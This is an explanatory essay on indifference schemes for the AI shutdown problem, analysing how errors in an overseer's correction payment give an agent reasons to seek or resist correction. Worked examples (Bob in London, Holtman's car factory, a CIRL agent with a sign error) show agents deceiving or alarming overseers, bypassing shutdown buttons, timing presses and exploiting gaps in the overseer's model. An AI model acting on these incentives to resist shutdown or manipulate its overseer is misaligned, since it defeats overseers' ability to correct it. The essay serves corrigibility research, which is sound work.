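# Indifference schemes when the overseer's world model and the agent's beliefs disagree

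## The shutdown button and the payment that offsets correction

An indifference scheme sets an artificial agent's goals so that the agent neither gains nor loses when people switch it off or give it a new goal. The scheme compensates the agent, in the units of its own goal, for whatever the agent loses through the correction. AI safety researchers devised it for the shutdown problem, which Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

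*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a shutdown button as a simple model of corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let its makers find and fix mistakes in it, including mistakes in its goals. The agent is the AI system, and the overseer is the person or institution that may correct it. A press is the event that triggers the correction, whether that means shutdown or a change of goal. The agent should pursue its normal goal u without a press and its corrected goal v after one. Both goals are utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are for the agent's purposes.

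### Why a fixed reward fails

An agent that maximises u has a reason to resist a press of the shutdown button. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. The agent predicts fewer paperclips if it is switched off, so it gives a higher score to any option that makes this less likely, even though it has no separate drive to survive. Writing a shutdown routine into the code doesn't solve this if the agent can edit the code, because deleting the routine also raises the expected number of paperclips.

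One could instead make shutdown part of the goal. Let the agent's total utility be u in worlds where the button isn't pressed and v in worlds where it is, with v giving a fixed reward for shutting down. The agent now has a reason to keep its shutdown routine, because it needs the routine to score well after a press. But unless the two cases happen to be worth the same, it also has a reason to steer towards the one worth more. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some u to make a press less likely if the shutdown reward is low enough, and to bring a press about if the reward is high enough.

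A fixed shutdown reward must fall within a narrow range to avoid giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press. In an invented example, the agent expects 100 units of u if the button isn't pressed, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. Deceiving the overseer cuts that chance to 10 percent but lowers u without a press to 98. With a shutdown reward of 50, honest behaviour is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, and deception is worth 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 50 = 93.2. Deception remains better than honesty until the reward reaches 95.5. Suppose the agent can also alarm the overseer, which raises the chance of a press to 90 percent with the same loss of u. This is better than honesty once the reward passes 100.5, so a fixed reward is safe only between 95.5 and 100.5. An agent good at persuasion would presumably give up little u to manipulate the overseer, and if it gave up only 0.02 units, the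 safe range would be 99.955 to 100.005.

Erring toward a larger payment is risky because it can give the agent a reason to want the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

Even a perfectly chosen constant reward for shutdown goes out of date, so the reward has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery, its prospects under u improve and it gains a motive to avoid the button press. If its plans go badly, the shutdown reward starts to look attractive. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reproduces an account by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same objection to rescaling the two utility functions once at the start, because the balance lasts only until the agent suffers a setback and tries to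 press the button.

### A payment equal to the loss from correction

Soares and colleagues build such a moving reward in a model with two decisions. The agent first takes an action a. It then makes an observation, which tells it whether a press has occurred. Finally it takes a second action, and utility depends on everything that has happened. For each first action the agent has a probability distribution over what it will observe. In the notation used here, its total utility U is:

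U = u, if there is no press

U = v + C(a), if there is a press

The term C(a) is the correction payment, and the whole scheme rests on its size:

C(a) = E[u | no press; a] − E[v | press; a]

The first expectation is the expected value of u if the agent takes action a and no press follows, and the second is the expected value of v if it takes a and a press follows. The first minus the second is the loss from correction. If the loss is negative, the payment is a charge. Soares and colleagues describe the two parts as a bonus, which removes the motive to prevent a press, and a penalty, which removes the motive to cause one.

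C depends only on the agent's first action, so it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change their ranking, so after a press the agent picks whichever action v ranks highest, and it shuts down if v rewards shutting down. The definition of C is therefore not circular, even though C is calculated from what the agent will do after a press, and that behavior depends on U, which contains C.

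Write q for the probability of a press given action a. The agent's expected total is then:

E[U; a] = (1 − q) × E[u | no press; a] + q × (E[v | press; a] + C(a))

= (1 − q) × E[u | no press; a] + q × E[u | no press; a]

= E[u | no press; a]

Substituting the definition of C gives the second line, and the two expectations of v then cancel. The third line does not contain q, so an action that only changes the chance of a press leaves the total unchanged, and one that sacrifices u to change that chance lowers it. In the earlier example, suppose shutting down is worth 5 units of v. The payment after a press is then 95 for honest behaviour and 93 for deception. The agent expects a total of 100 from honesty and 98 from deception, whatever the odds of a press, so it has no reason to deceive. Throughout, "indifference" means that the agent would sacrifice nothing to make a press more or less likely.

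The penalty term also stops the agent from using its present job to increase its reward in the next one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert venue. Early in the evening, the robot hands out wristbands that mark people as old enough to drink, and it loses reward if a human check catches a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it earns reward for serving anyone with a wristband. A robot that maximises the sum of both rewards gives everybody a wristband, because the risk of a check is only 1 percent and each wristband allows a later sale. It expects about 0.99 units of reward per customer, against about 0.50 from sorting people by how old they look. If the change of job instead triggers a payment of the kind above, the payment falls by the value of the extra sales the robot has arranged. The robot then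 gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves anyone with a wristband once it reaches the bar.

This same cancellation makes the agent careless about correction. Before a press, it behaves exactly like a u-maximiser that is certain no press will come. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment of shutdown, derives the same behaviour for the scheme. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. It would not sacrifice even a little u to make the machines halt safely after a press, however badly v scores runaway machinery. The penalty term shrinks by as much as v does, so the agent loses nothing. Indifference therefore falls well short of the active cooperation that "corrigibility" suggests. Ignoring the possibility of a press also leads the agent to make bad bets.

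### Armstrong's detonator

The idea is older than the two-step model. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's remedy is to let a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off, and to adjust the AI's utility so that it values both outcomes equally. The adjustment compares worlds that share a history up to the event. In the worlds where the explosives go off, it subtracts the expected utility of those worlds and adds the expected utility of the worlds where they don't. The designers can then make detonation very likely in practice, and the AI will still be indifferent to it.

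The adjustment appealed to Armstrong because nobody has to understand u. If the designers knew exactly how much the AI valued defection, they could set that value to zero. The adjustment works even when the utility function is too complicated for anyone to read, provided that someone can compute its expected values. Arbital calls Armstrong's report the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, though an unsuccessful one. Soares and colleagues credit Armstrong with the technique.

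*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an alternative then under discussion, which was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to define for a machine, and that planting a false belief in a very capable system could have effects nobody can predict. Changing the AI's values avoids the false belief. The paper also extends the scheme from shutdown to any change of goal, from u to v. When signalled to switch, the agent adopts v, minus the v it would expect after the switch, plus the u it would expect had the switch failed. Apart from a running constant, this is v + C.

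These authors differ in what they compare a press with. Soares and colleagues use the worlds in which no press occurs. In Armstrong's version, a signal travels down a wire and a random event has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the comparison is with worlds where the overseer pressed but the signal failed to get through. *Indifference utility functions*, a short note that sets out the wire version as a single utility function, calls C the "compensatory rewards". The choice of comparison matters in practice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the payment equals what the agent would expect once it had reached the button, and finds that the agent may still have a reason to route around the button. The paper suggests paying what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

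### Alice and Bob in London

A story posted to a forum in 2025 illustrates the offsetting payment. Bob is crossing London to Tower Bridge, where he will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight, so he hurries. Alice is elsewhere in the city, carrying a transmitter with a button. If Alice presses it, deliberately or by accident, or Bob snatches it and presses it himself, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. The device then locates him, calculates the expected travel time to each place, and adjusts his reward so that his expected earnings stay the same.

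Suppose the button is pressed at ten o'clock, with 120 minutes left, when the device estimates that Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from St Paul's. Carrying on to the bridge would have earned him £100. Going to St Paul's earns him £90, and the device adds £10. In the terms above, u is the money for reaching the bridge, v is the money for reaching St Paul's, and C is the £10.

Bob has no reason to chase Alice for the transmitter or to avoid her, and he won't prepare for a change of plan. If a route one minute longer would take him close to both landmarks, he won't take it, because the detour would certainly cost him £1 and the device will make up any shortfall. The arrangement still works when traffic changes, as long as the device uses the conditions and projections at the moment of the press. The device doesn't have to calculate the payments. Someone could write out the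 payment for every position and time in advance, or an actuary could settle the account afterwards.

This depends on Bob agreeing with the device's travel times. He values a press by how long he thinks each journey will take, so the £10 exactly offsets his loss only if he also thinks St Paul's is ten minutes further than the bridge. If he knows a short cut to St Paul's that the device's estimate leaves out, the £10 is more than his loss and he gains from a press.

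### Whose forecast sets the payment

The derivation relies on the same condition. Its second line holds because the v that C subtracts equals the v the agent expects after a press, and the u that C adds equals the u the agent expects without one. Both equalities hold automatically in the model of Soares and colleagues, which uses the agent's own probability distribution both to choose the action and to calculate the payment.

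Other versions define the payment using the agent's own estimates. Armstrong's 2010 report calculates the adjustment from the AI's own probability estimates. Armstrong's 2017 note, *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives the payment as a difference between two expected values and specifies that they are "the agent's own valuation". In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the agent receives what it would expect "on its own estimation" had it not shut down.

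Armstrong and O'Rourke are the most explicit about what happens when the agent is mistaken. In their paper, a world model specifies the states the world can be in, what the agent can observe and do, and how probable each change of state is. They assume for convenience that the agent knows and uses the true model. But in a two-sentence section on the agent's own probability, they add that if the agent's estimate differs from the truth, their methods must use the agent's estimate. When the agent's model is wrong, a payment computed from that same model still keeps the agent indifferent, but one computed from the true model may not.

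An overseer may have trouble meeting this condition, and may not want to, because it would have to read the agent's forecasts or let the agent compute its own compensation. Armstrong noted in 2010 that people are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds in the way the adjustment needs, and that an AI would be much better at it, but that giving the AI this job is potentially dangerous. A careful overseer might well prefer to calculate C from its own world model, which it can inspect and has reason to trust. We then need to know how the agent behaves if its beliefs differ from that model.

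## What the agent gains when the two forecasts differ

Suppose the overseer calculates the correction payment from its own world model, while the agent chooses its actions by different beliefs. E will still stand for the agent's expectations, and F for the overseer's forecasts of the same quantities. The payment is then:

C(a) = F[u | no press; a] − F[v | press; a]

The agent works out its loss from correction with E instead of F. The gap, g(a), is the overseer's estimate of the loss minus the agent's:

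g(a) = C(a) − (E[u | no press; a] − E[v | press; a])

If the gap is positive, the agent expects the payment to exceed its loss. Write q(a) for the probability that the agent itself gives to a press after action a. Its expected total is:

E[U; a] = (1 − q(a)) × E[u | no press; a] + q(a) × (E[v | press; a] + C(a))

= E[u | no press; a] + q(a) × g(a)

The second line comes from replacing C(a) with the agent's own estimate of its loss plus the gap. When the gap is zero, the last term vanishes and the agent is indifferent, as before. Otherwise the chance of a press affects the agent's choices, and the agent seeks a press if the gap is positive and resists one if it is negative.

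An error in the compensation term C does no harm after the button is pressed, because C is still a constant. It causes problems only while the agent can still influence whether anyone presses the button.

### How much the agent will give up

The gap is also the most u the agent will give up for each unit of probability it can shift. If an action raises the chance of a press by d, leaves the gap g unchanged and lowers u by x units, the agent gains from it whenever x is less than d × g. In the earlier example, deceiving the overseer and alarming the overseer each lowered u by 2 units and shifted the chance of a press by 40 percentage points. The agent therefore deceives if the gap is below −5 and raises the alarm if it is above +5. The range in between, where it does neither, narrows as manipulation requires giving up less u, just as Soares and colleagues note for a fixed shutdown reward.

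When tampering with the button has no downside for the agent, any gap between its prospects with and without a press is enough to motivate tampering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can leave its button alone, prevent a press or press the button itself. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it reliably prevents a press if it prefers its prospects without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers its prospects after one. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and Thorstad notes that some natural replies to the theorem deny this. An agent that dislikes tampering could tolerate a gap up to the size of that dislike, but an indifference scheme alone doesn't make the agent dislike tampering.

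Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent must not encourage its own shutdown, since encouraging it may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. But a positive gap makes the agent try to get the button pressed wherever the overseer has overestimated the agent's loss, whether or not the agent is about to do harm.

Simulations support the direction of these effects. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) modelled an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 units for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. It earns 1 unit for each electric car throughout. In any time step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, the public presses the button after the sixth time step.

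In one set of runs, Holtman left out the correction term and varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent did not lobby when the reward was exactly 2 units per car. It lobbied to delay the press at 1.5 or less, and to bring it forward at 2.5 or more.

Another run used a correction payment, but at only 90 percent of the full amount. The agent spent two steps lobbying for a later press. Holtman had shaved the payment on purpose, to give the agent some concern for what would happen after a press, and in that respect the change worked. Offered a second assembly line, the agent built one that would obey a stop signal, whereas the fully compensated agent didn't care whether the new line could be stopped. The formula accounts for both effects. Underpaying by a tenth creates a gap of minus one tenth of the loss, and in the two-step model the agent's total becomes:

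E[U; a] = (1 − 0.1q) × E[u | no press; a] + 0.1q × E[v | press; a]

The agent now gives v a small weight, so it preserves its ability to stop. It also has a small incentive to lower q. Holtman's simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so its lobbying can only come from the shortfall in the compensation term.

### Which disagreements matter

Rearranging the definition of the gap shows which errors contribute to it:

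g(a) = (F[u | no press; a] − E[u | no press; a]) − (F[v | press; a] − E[v | press; a])

The first bracket is the amount by which the overseer's forecast of u exceeds the agent's, and the second is the same difference for v. If the overseer is too optimistic by the same amount about both u and v, the errors cancel. In the London example, suppose roadworks that the device doesn't account for add ten minutes to both of Bob's possible journeys. Tower Bridge is then 30 minutes away and St Paul's 40, but the device estimates 20 and 30. A press still costs Bob £10, and the device still pays £10.

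The errors have to match in absolute size. If Bob walks faster than the device assumes, so that each journey takes four fifths of the estimated time, the bridge is 16 minutes away and St Paul's is 24. He loses £8 and ends up £2 ahead overall.

This cancellation helps most when the agent's goal changes, because the same facts about the world affect both u and v. It helps little with shutdown, because a designer may well give the agent a fixed score for shutting down. Both parties can forecast that score exactly, so there is no second error to offset an error about u. If the overseer overestimates by 20 units what the agent would achieve by carrying on, the compensation it gives the agent is 20 units too high.

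Disagreement over the chance of a press does not create a gap. The payment depends on forecasts of what would happen with and without a press, and neither forecast includes the probability of one. Even if the overseer thinks a press very unlikely and the agent thinks it almost certain, the agent is still indifferent as long as they agree on how much it would lose from a press. If they disagree about the loss, the agent weights the gap by its own probability of a press.

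Bob's beliefs and the device's model do have to agree about the circumstances in which presses happen. Bob might believe that Alice presses mainly on evenings when the road to the bridge floods, while the device's model treats her presses as random. The two then differ about what evenings without a press are like, which changes their forecasts of u and therefore affects the gap.

### London with the wrong travel times

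Suppose again that the press comes at ten o'clock, with 120 minutes left, and that the device estimates that the bridge is 20 minutes away and St Paul's is 30. The device pays £10 whatever Bob knows. The table shows what a press is worth to him.

| What Bob knows | Minutes to the bridge | Minutes to St Paul's | Bob's loss from a press | Payment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the device lacks | 20 | 30 | £10 | £10 | £0 |
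| A short cut to St Paul's | 20 | 22 | £2 | £10 | +£8 |
| A closed road near St Paul's | 20 | 45 | £25 | £10 | −£15 |
| A blocked route to the bridge | 50 | 30 | −£20 | £10 | +£30 |

With the short cut, Bob earns £108 at St Paul's (£98 plus the £10), compared with £100 for carrying on to the bridge. If Alice wasn't going to press the button, he would spend up to eight minutes of his journey finding her and getting her to press it. If he could only raise the chance of a press from one in four to three in four, he would spend up to four minutes. With the closed road, he would earn £85 (£75 plus the £10), so he would give up as much as £15 to prevent a press that was otherwise certain.

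The blocked route produces the largest gap because the device counts Bob's gain as a loss. Bob would earn only £70 by continuing to the bridge and £90 by switching to St Paul's, so the correction gains him £20. A device with an accurate forecast would charge him £20, but this one pays him £10 on top of that gain.

The formula contains Bob's beliefs and the device's estimates, but not the real travel times. If Bob wrongly believes there is a short cut, he therefore chases Alice just as eagerly and finds out afterwards that he has wasted his time. Having a more accurate world model than the agent doesn't protect the overseer. Improving the model helps only if the agent's beliefs are accurate too, so that the two converge.

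If C is too large, the overseer loses no money, because C is only a term in the agent's utility function. The harm to the overseer comes from the time the agent spends on the button and whatever it does to get the button pressed.

### Choosing when to be corrected

Gaps vary from place to place, and an agent that can influence the timing of its correction can gain from this. Say the gap is +£8 in half of the places Bob might be and −£15 in the other half. If Alice always presses the button, at a moment unrelated to where Bob is, he loses £3.50 on average. If Bob holds the transmitter, he presses it only in the places where the gap is positive, and he gains £4 on average.

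Written for any number of places, the average of q × g is:

average gain = (average q × average g) + covariance of q and g

The covariance measures how strongly presses tend to occur where the gap is high. With Bob in control, q is 1 in the good places and 0 in the bad ones, so the first term is 0.5 × −£3.50, or −£1.75, and the covariance is £5.75. Bob also gains from any partial influence that makes Alice a little more likely to press in the good places or a little less likely to press in the bad ones.

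Bob can therefore gain even if the overseer's estimates are right on average. If the gap were +£10 in half the places and −£10 in the rest, the estimates would be unbiased, but control of the button would still be worth £5 to him. His expected gain grows with more opportunities. Suppose he passes through three places, each with an independent 50% chance of a gap of +£8. He can wait for a place with that gap and has a seven in eight chance of finding one, so his expected gain is £7, compared with £4 if he passed through only one place.

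Cutting every payment by a safety margin reduces Bob's motive to press but increases his motive to avoid a press. If the device holds back £8 each time, he no longer gains by pressing anywhere. But the gap in the bad places falls to −£23, so he will give up as much as £23 there to avoid a press.

Bob needs some idea of what the device will pay. If he can't predict its estimate for a particular place, he has to act on the payment he expects, and he can't take small differences between places into account. But he could learn that its estimates always leave out a certain short cut without knowing how the device works.

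### Choosing actions that the overseer misjudges

The gap depends on the agent's first action as well as on the moment of the press. If the two parties agree about v after a press, the formula takes a simple form:

E[U; a] = (1 − q) × E[u | no press; a] + q × F[u | no press; a]

The agent maximises a weighted average of its own forecast of u and the overseer's, where the weight on the overseer's forecast is the chance of a press. An agent that expects correction is therefore rewarded for plans that score well under the overseer's model, including plans the agent knows are bad.

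Suppose the device's map shows a fast boat to Tower Bridge from a nearby pier, but Bob knows that the boat has stopped running. Going via the pier adds three minutes to his walk to the bridge. At the pier, the device estimates that he is five minutes from the bridge, but he is 20 minutes away on foot, so a press there overpays him by £15. If the gap is zero everywhere else, the detour is worthwhile when the chance of a press exceeds one in five. Once he is there, he also has a £15 incentive to get the button pressed.

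If the button isn't pressed, Bob arrives late, and the owner of the goal u is worse off. In the earlier cases, Bob's dealings with the button were a distraction from a sensible route, but in the pier case the error in the payment has changed the route itself.

A capable agent makes this worse because it considers more options. Suppose the overseer's errors about different actions are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 units. The expected gap for an action picked at random is zero, but the expected largest gap is about 15 units among ten actions, 25 among a hundred, and 32 among a thousand. Real errors will be less regular than this. Some actions are so unlike anything the overseer's model was built on that its forecasts for them may be wildly wrong, and a wide search is likely to find these actions. Checking the model against the agent's ordinary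 behaviour would reveal little of this problem, because ordinary behaviour includes few such actions.

Holtman warns of a closely related problem. A powerful agent with an imperfect world model needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are and lower the utility it assigns to actions with uncertain outcomes. Otherwise, Holtman argues, the agent will be drawn to plans that score well only because its model predicts their results badly.

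Holtman is discussing mistakes in the agent's own model. An agent with such a mistake chooses an action because it believes the wrong forecast, then gets less than it expected. When the mistake is in the overseer's model, the agent can know that the forecast is wrong and still gain, because its compensatory reward is based on that forecast. Better reasoning therefore helps protect an agent from mistakes in its own model, but it also helps the agent find mistakes in the overseer's.

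Holtman's remedy doesn't carry over easily either. An agent becomes cautious when it marks down uncertain outcomes in its own utility. If the overseer instead marks down its forecast of u, the agent's compensation falls, and the gap for unfamiliar actions turns negative. The agent then no longer gains by seeking a press after an unfamiliar action. But if such an action looks good enough for other reasons, the agent will take it anyway and then resist correction, most strongly where the overseer's model is least reliable.

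### A button for an agent with the wrong goal

An overseer most needs a shutdown button when something in the agent has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* works through a series of small decision problems with such an agent. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to learn what a person wants from the person's actions.

In each problem, a person recommends an action at every step, and the agent decides whether to follow the advice. The rewards depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows θ, so the agent infers it from the recommendations, assuming that the person nearly always recommends the best action. There is also a 10 percent chance that the agent's reward function contains a sign error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* specifies that the agent does not know this is possible.

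The agent starts with a choice between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A faulty agent calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, so it expects either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no recommendation can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the person's expected reward by 2.5, which makes it negative because no outcome is worth more than 2.

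The paper then places a shutdown button on the risky path. The button has no effect if the agent can choose whether to obey, because a faulty agent prefers 2 or 54 to the 0 it gets for shutting down. Hard-coding the agent to obey solves this problem. The person recommends the safe option and then shutdown, which earns 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty agent can bypass the button, it does, because even a person content to let it continue might press the button by mistake. Bypassing the button brings back the loss of 50.

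A reward for shutting down is meant to remove this motive. The next table lists the versions in the paper, all of which hard-code the agent to obey.

| Reward for shutting down | Reward for going round the button | What the faulty agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Goes round the button |
| 100 | 0 | Goes to the button and shuts down, as a sound agent also does |
| 2 + 52θ | −0.01 | Goes to the button and shuts down when told to |
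| 2 + 52θ | +0.01 | Goes round the button |

A reward of 100 is more than any agent could earn by carrying on, so even a sound agent heads for shutdown and the person gets nothing. The last two rows use the naive indifference payment, which is set by the agent's expectations at the button. For a sound agent, this payment is 2 − 52θ. The faulty agent accepts shutdown if it would lose 0.01 by going round the button and avoids shutdown if it would gain 0.01. According to the paper, a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for the hardware in the button.

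Holtman found the same sensitivity to small differences in the car factory with a full correction payment. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced output in that step by 1 percent, but did one or the other when that raised output by 1 percent. Holtman's solution is to make the agent lose more by tampering. In one design, the agent keeps its normal goal only while a remote centre keeps sending messages signed with a key that the agent doesn't have. By the same arithmetic as in the deception example, a larger loss from tampering also allows a larger gap between the two forecasts, but it doesn't protect against an agent that can persuade its overseer to do what it wants.

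The revised compensating reward in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* equals what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, so it includes the stray 0.01. This removes the motive to bypass the button, but it leaves the agent with an exact tie and nothing to determine its choice. The person could break ties, but the agent would then have to defer to the person at every button and wherever else its actions could change the chance of shutdown. The paper objects that this defeats the purpose of giving the agent autonomy, and it leaves the problem unsolved.

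These examples contain two kinds of error. The sign error is in the reward model and makes the agent prefer the risky option when θ is 1, which is why the person needs a button. The reward of 100 and the missing 0.01 are errors in the payment, and they affect sound agents too. With the naive payment and a benefit of 0.01, any agent prefers going around the button to walking up to it. A sound agent does no harm by going around it, because it takes the risky path only when the person wants it to.

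The sign error creates no gap in the last two rows because the payment there is 2 + 52θ, which the designers can obtain only from the agent's own faulty reward function. A careful overseer would presumably calculate the payment from the correct function instead. If θ is 0, both functions give 2, so the payment is the same. If θ is 1, the overseer values the risky path at −50 and charges the agent 50 for being stopped. Once the recommendations have convinced the agent that θ is 1, it expects 54 from carrying on, so the gap is −104. The correct calculation therefore gives the agent a strong motive to avoid the button in the very case the button was installed for. To make the agent indifferent, the overseer would have to pay it 54 units for abandoning a plan that the overseer believes would have lost 50.

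The disagreement can be about something other than the reward function. According to the paper, a wrong prior or a faulty discount rate, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, would cause similar problems. An agent that had the correct reward function but was certain θ was 0 would expect 2 from the risky path. Its gap against the overseer's charge of 50 would be −52.

Basing the compensation on the agent's own estimate avoids these gaps. In the LessWrong post *what is wrong with this approach to corrigibility*, a contributor proposes a button that destroys the AI and at the same moment grants it a reward equal to its expected future reward, by the AI's estimate and "not some outside estimate". The contributor expects this to be easy, since many reinforcement learning systems already store such an estimate as a number. One objection in the replies is that noise in the AI's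 world model could still tip it into resisting. This won't happen if the agent plans with the same number that sets the compensation. But if it makes a new estimate when it plans, the two estimates will differ by chance, which creates the same kind of gap within a single agent.

Testing an agent's predictions before relying on it can fail to reveal how far its beliefs differ from the overseer's. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes an agent that follows a person's instructions for a trial period, then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those instructions well. Its world model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as a single action, and whenever the agent decides on this combined action, it performs the bad one. During the trial, it sees the person choose the combined action every time and scores its own predictions as perfect. It then performs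 the bad action at every step. If the good action is shutting down, the agent passes the test and then ignores every instruction to shut down.

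## Different information, different priors and limited reasoning

An agent acts on the payment it expects, so the overseer's estimate can be wrong in a particular case and still leave the agent indifferent.

Let L be the true loss from correction, which depends on facts that either party may not know. The overseer pays its estimate of this loss, F[L]. The gap is then E[F[L]] − E[L], where E draws on everything the agent knows at that moment, and the agent is indifferent when:

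E[F[L]] = E[L]

The agent must expect the overseer's estimate to equal its own on average. This unbiasedness condition must hold separately in every situation where the agent can influence the press. The device with errors of +£10 and −£10 did not meet it, even though the errors averaged to zero, because Bob could tell the places apart.

### A loss of 0 or 20

Suppose the agent's loss from a press is either 0 or 20 units, and the overseer is equally likely to press in either case. Both parties start with a prior (a belief held before any evidence) of one half on each. Only the overseer then learns which it is. The agent expects to lose 10 units. Its compensation will be 0 or 20 with equal probability, so it also expects to receive 10 and has no reason to seek or resist a press.

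If only the agent learns whether the loss is 0 or 20, the overseer's compensation is 10 units either way. The agent would then give up as much as 10 units of u to cause a press when the loss is 0 or to prevent one when the loss is 20. If it fully controlled the button, it would press only when the loss is 0 and gain 5 units on average.

Even when neither the agent nor the overseer has any evidence, their priors can differ. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to a loss of 20 and the overseer assigns it 0.5, the agent expects to lose 16 and receive 10 in compensation. The gap is −6, so the agent resists correction whether or not the loss would occur.

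Giving the overseer evidence about the loss narrows this gap. Suppose the overseer will receive a signal that is right 80 percent of the time. If the signal indicates a loss of 20, the overseer assigns that loss a probability of 0.8 and pays 16. If it indicates a loss of 0, the overseer pays 4. The agent thinks the signal will indicate 20 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it expects a payment of 0.68 × 16 + 0.32 × 4 = 12.16, and the gap shrinks to −3.84. More generally, a signal that is right with probability r leaves a gap of −24 × r × (1 − r), which is −2.16 at 90 percent and about −0.24 at 99 percent. If the overseer can verify the loss, the agent expects to receive 20 with probability 0.8, or 16 on average, and the gap disappears.

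| Situation | Agent's estimate of its loss | Payment the agent expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prior, overseer informed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Same prior, agent knows the loss is 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Same prior, agent knows the loss is 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Different priors, no evidence | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| Different priors, overseer has an 80 percent signal | 16 | 12.16 | −3.84 |
| Different priors, overseer verifies the loss | 16 | 16 | 0 |

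The signal helps less if the agent also sees it and can still influence the press. After a signal of 20, the agent estimates its loss at 18.82 and the overseer compensates it with 16, a gap of −2.82. After a signal of 0, the agent estimates its loss at 10 and the overseer compensates it with 4, a gap of −6, which is as large as with no signal.

The two parties also need to agree on how reliable the signal is. If the overseer believes the signal is right 80 percent of the time and the agent believes it is right only 30 percent of the time, the signal widens the gap from −6 to −7.44. Economists often assume that enough shared experience will remove disagreement. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) points out that the existing results behind this assumption concern people who are certain how to interpret the signals they see.

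Verification works whatever the priors are, but it is hard to do. The loss from correction depends on the difference between what happened after a press and what would have happened without one, and nobody can observe both. An actuary could look up the evening's traffic on Bob's two routes, but an overseer that has shut down an agent halfway through a long project would have to work out how the rest of the project would have gone.

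### When an estimate predicts a later estimate

The case of the informed overseer follows from the law of iterated expectations. If two estimates come from the same prior, and the later one uses at least the evidence behind the earlier one, then the earlier estimate equals the expected value of the later one. For example, if a forecaster expects tomorrow's forecast of the same quantity to be higher, today's forecast is too low.

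The rule doesn't work in reverse. When the agent is informed, the overseer correctly expects the agent's estimate to be 10 on average. But an agent that knows the loss is 20 expects the overseer's estimate to be 10, so it resists.

Armstrong's forum post *Double indifference is better indifference* applies the same property to an agent that may replace its own estimator, the procedure that turns its world model into expected values, before its goal changes. Number the estimators in the order the agent uses them, and write E_i for an earlier one and E_j for a later one. Armstrong calls them sequentially unbiased if, for every quantity X:

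E_i[E_j[X]] = E_i[X]

Ordinary indifference is then enough. Suppose the agent changes its estimator once, from i to j, and its goal later changes from u to v. The correction payment is calculated with the estimator in use when the goal changes, so it is E_j[u | no change of goal] − E_j[v | change of goal]. While the agent still uses estimator i, it expects this payment to equal E_i[u | no change of goal] − E_i[v | change of goal], which is its own estimate of the loss, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the change of goal. Armstrong extends the argument backwards to any number of earlier changes of estimator, leaving aside some questions of convergence, and proposes extra payments for agents whose estimators lack the property.

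If an overseer's model replaces the later estimator, the condition is satisfied when the overseer shares the agent's prior and knows everything relevant that the agent knows. This is a strong assumption, because an agent will often know more than its overseer about its own plans and their progress.

### Comparing estimates

An overseer that lacks some of the agent's evidence might still learn from the agent's estimate. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

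Each person's evidence divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person knows only which cell contains the true state. The proof uses the smallest set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both people. If it is common knowledge that one person's probability is 0.3, it must be 0.3 in each of that person's cells in the set, and so 0.3 across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the other person. Both probabilities come from the same prior over the same set, so they must be equal.

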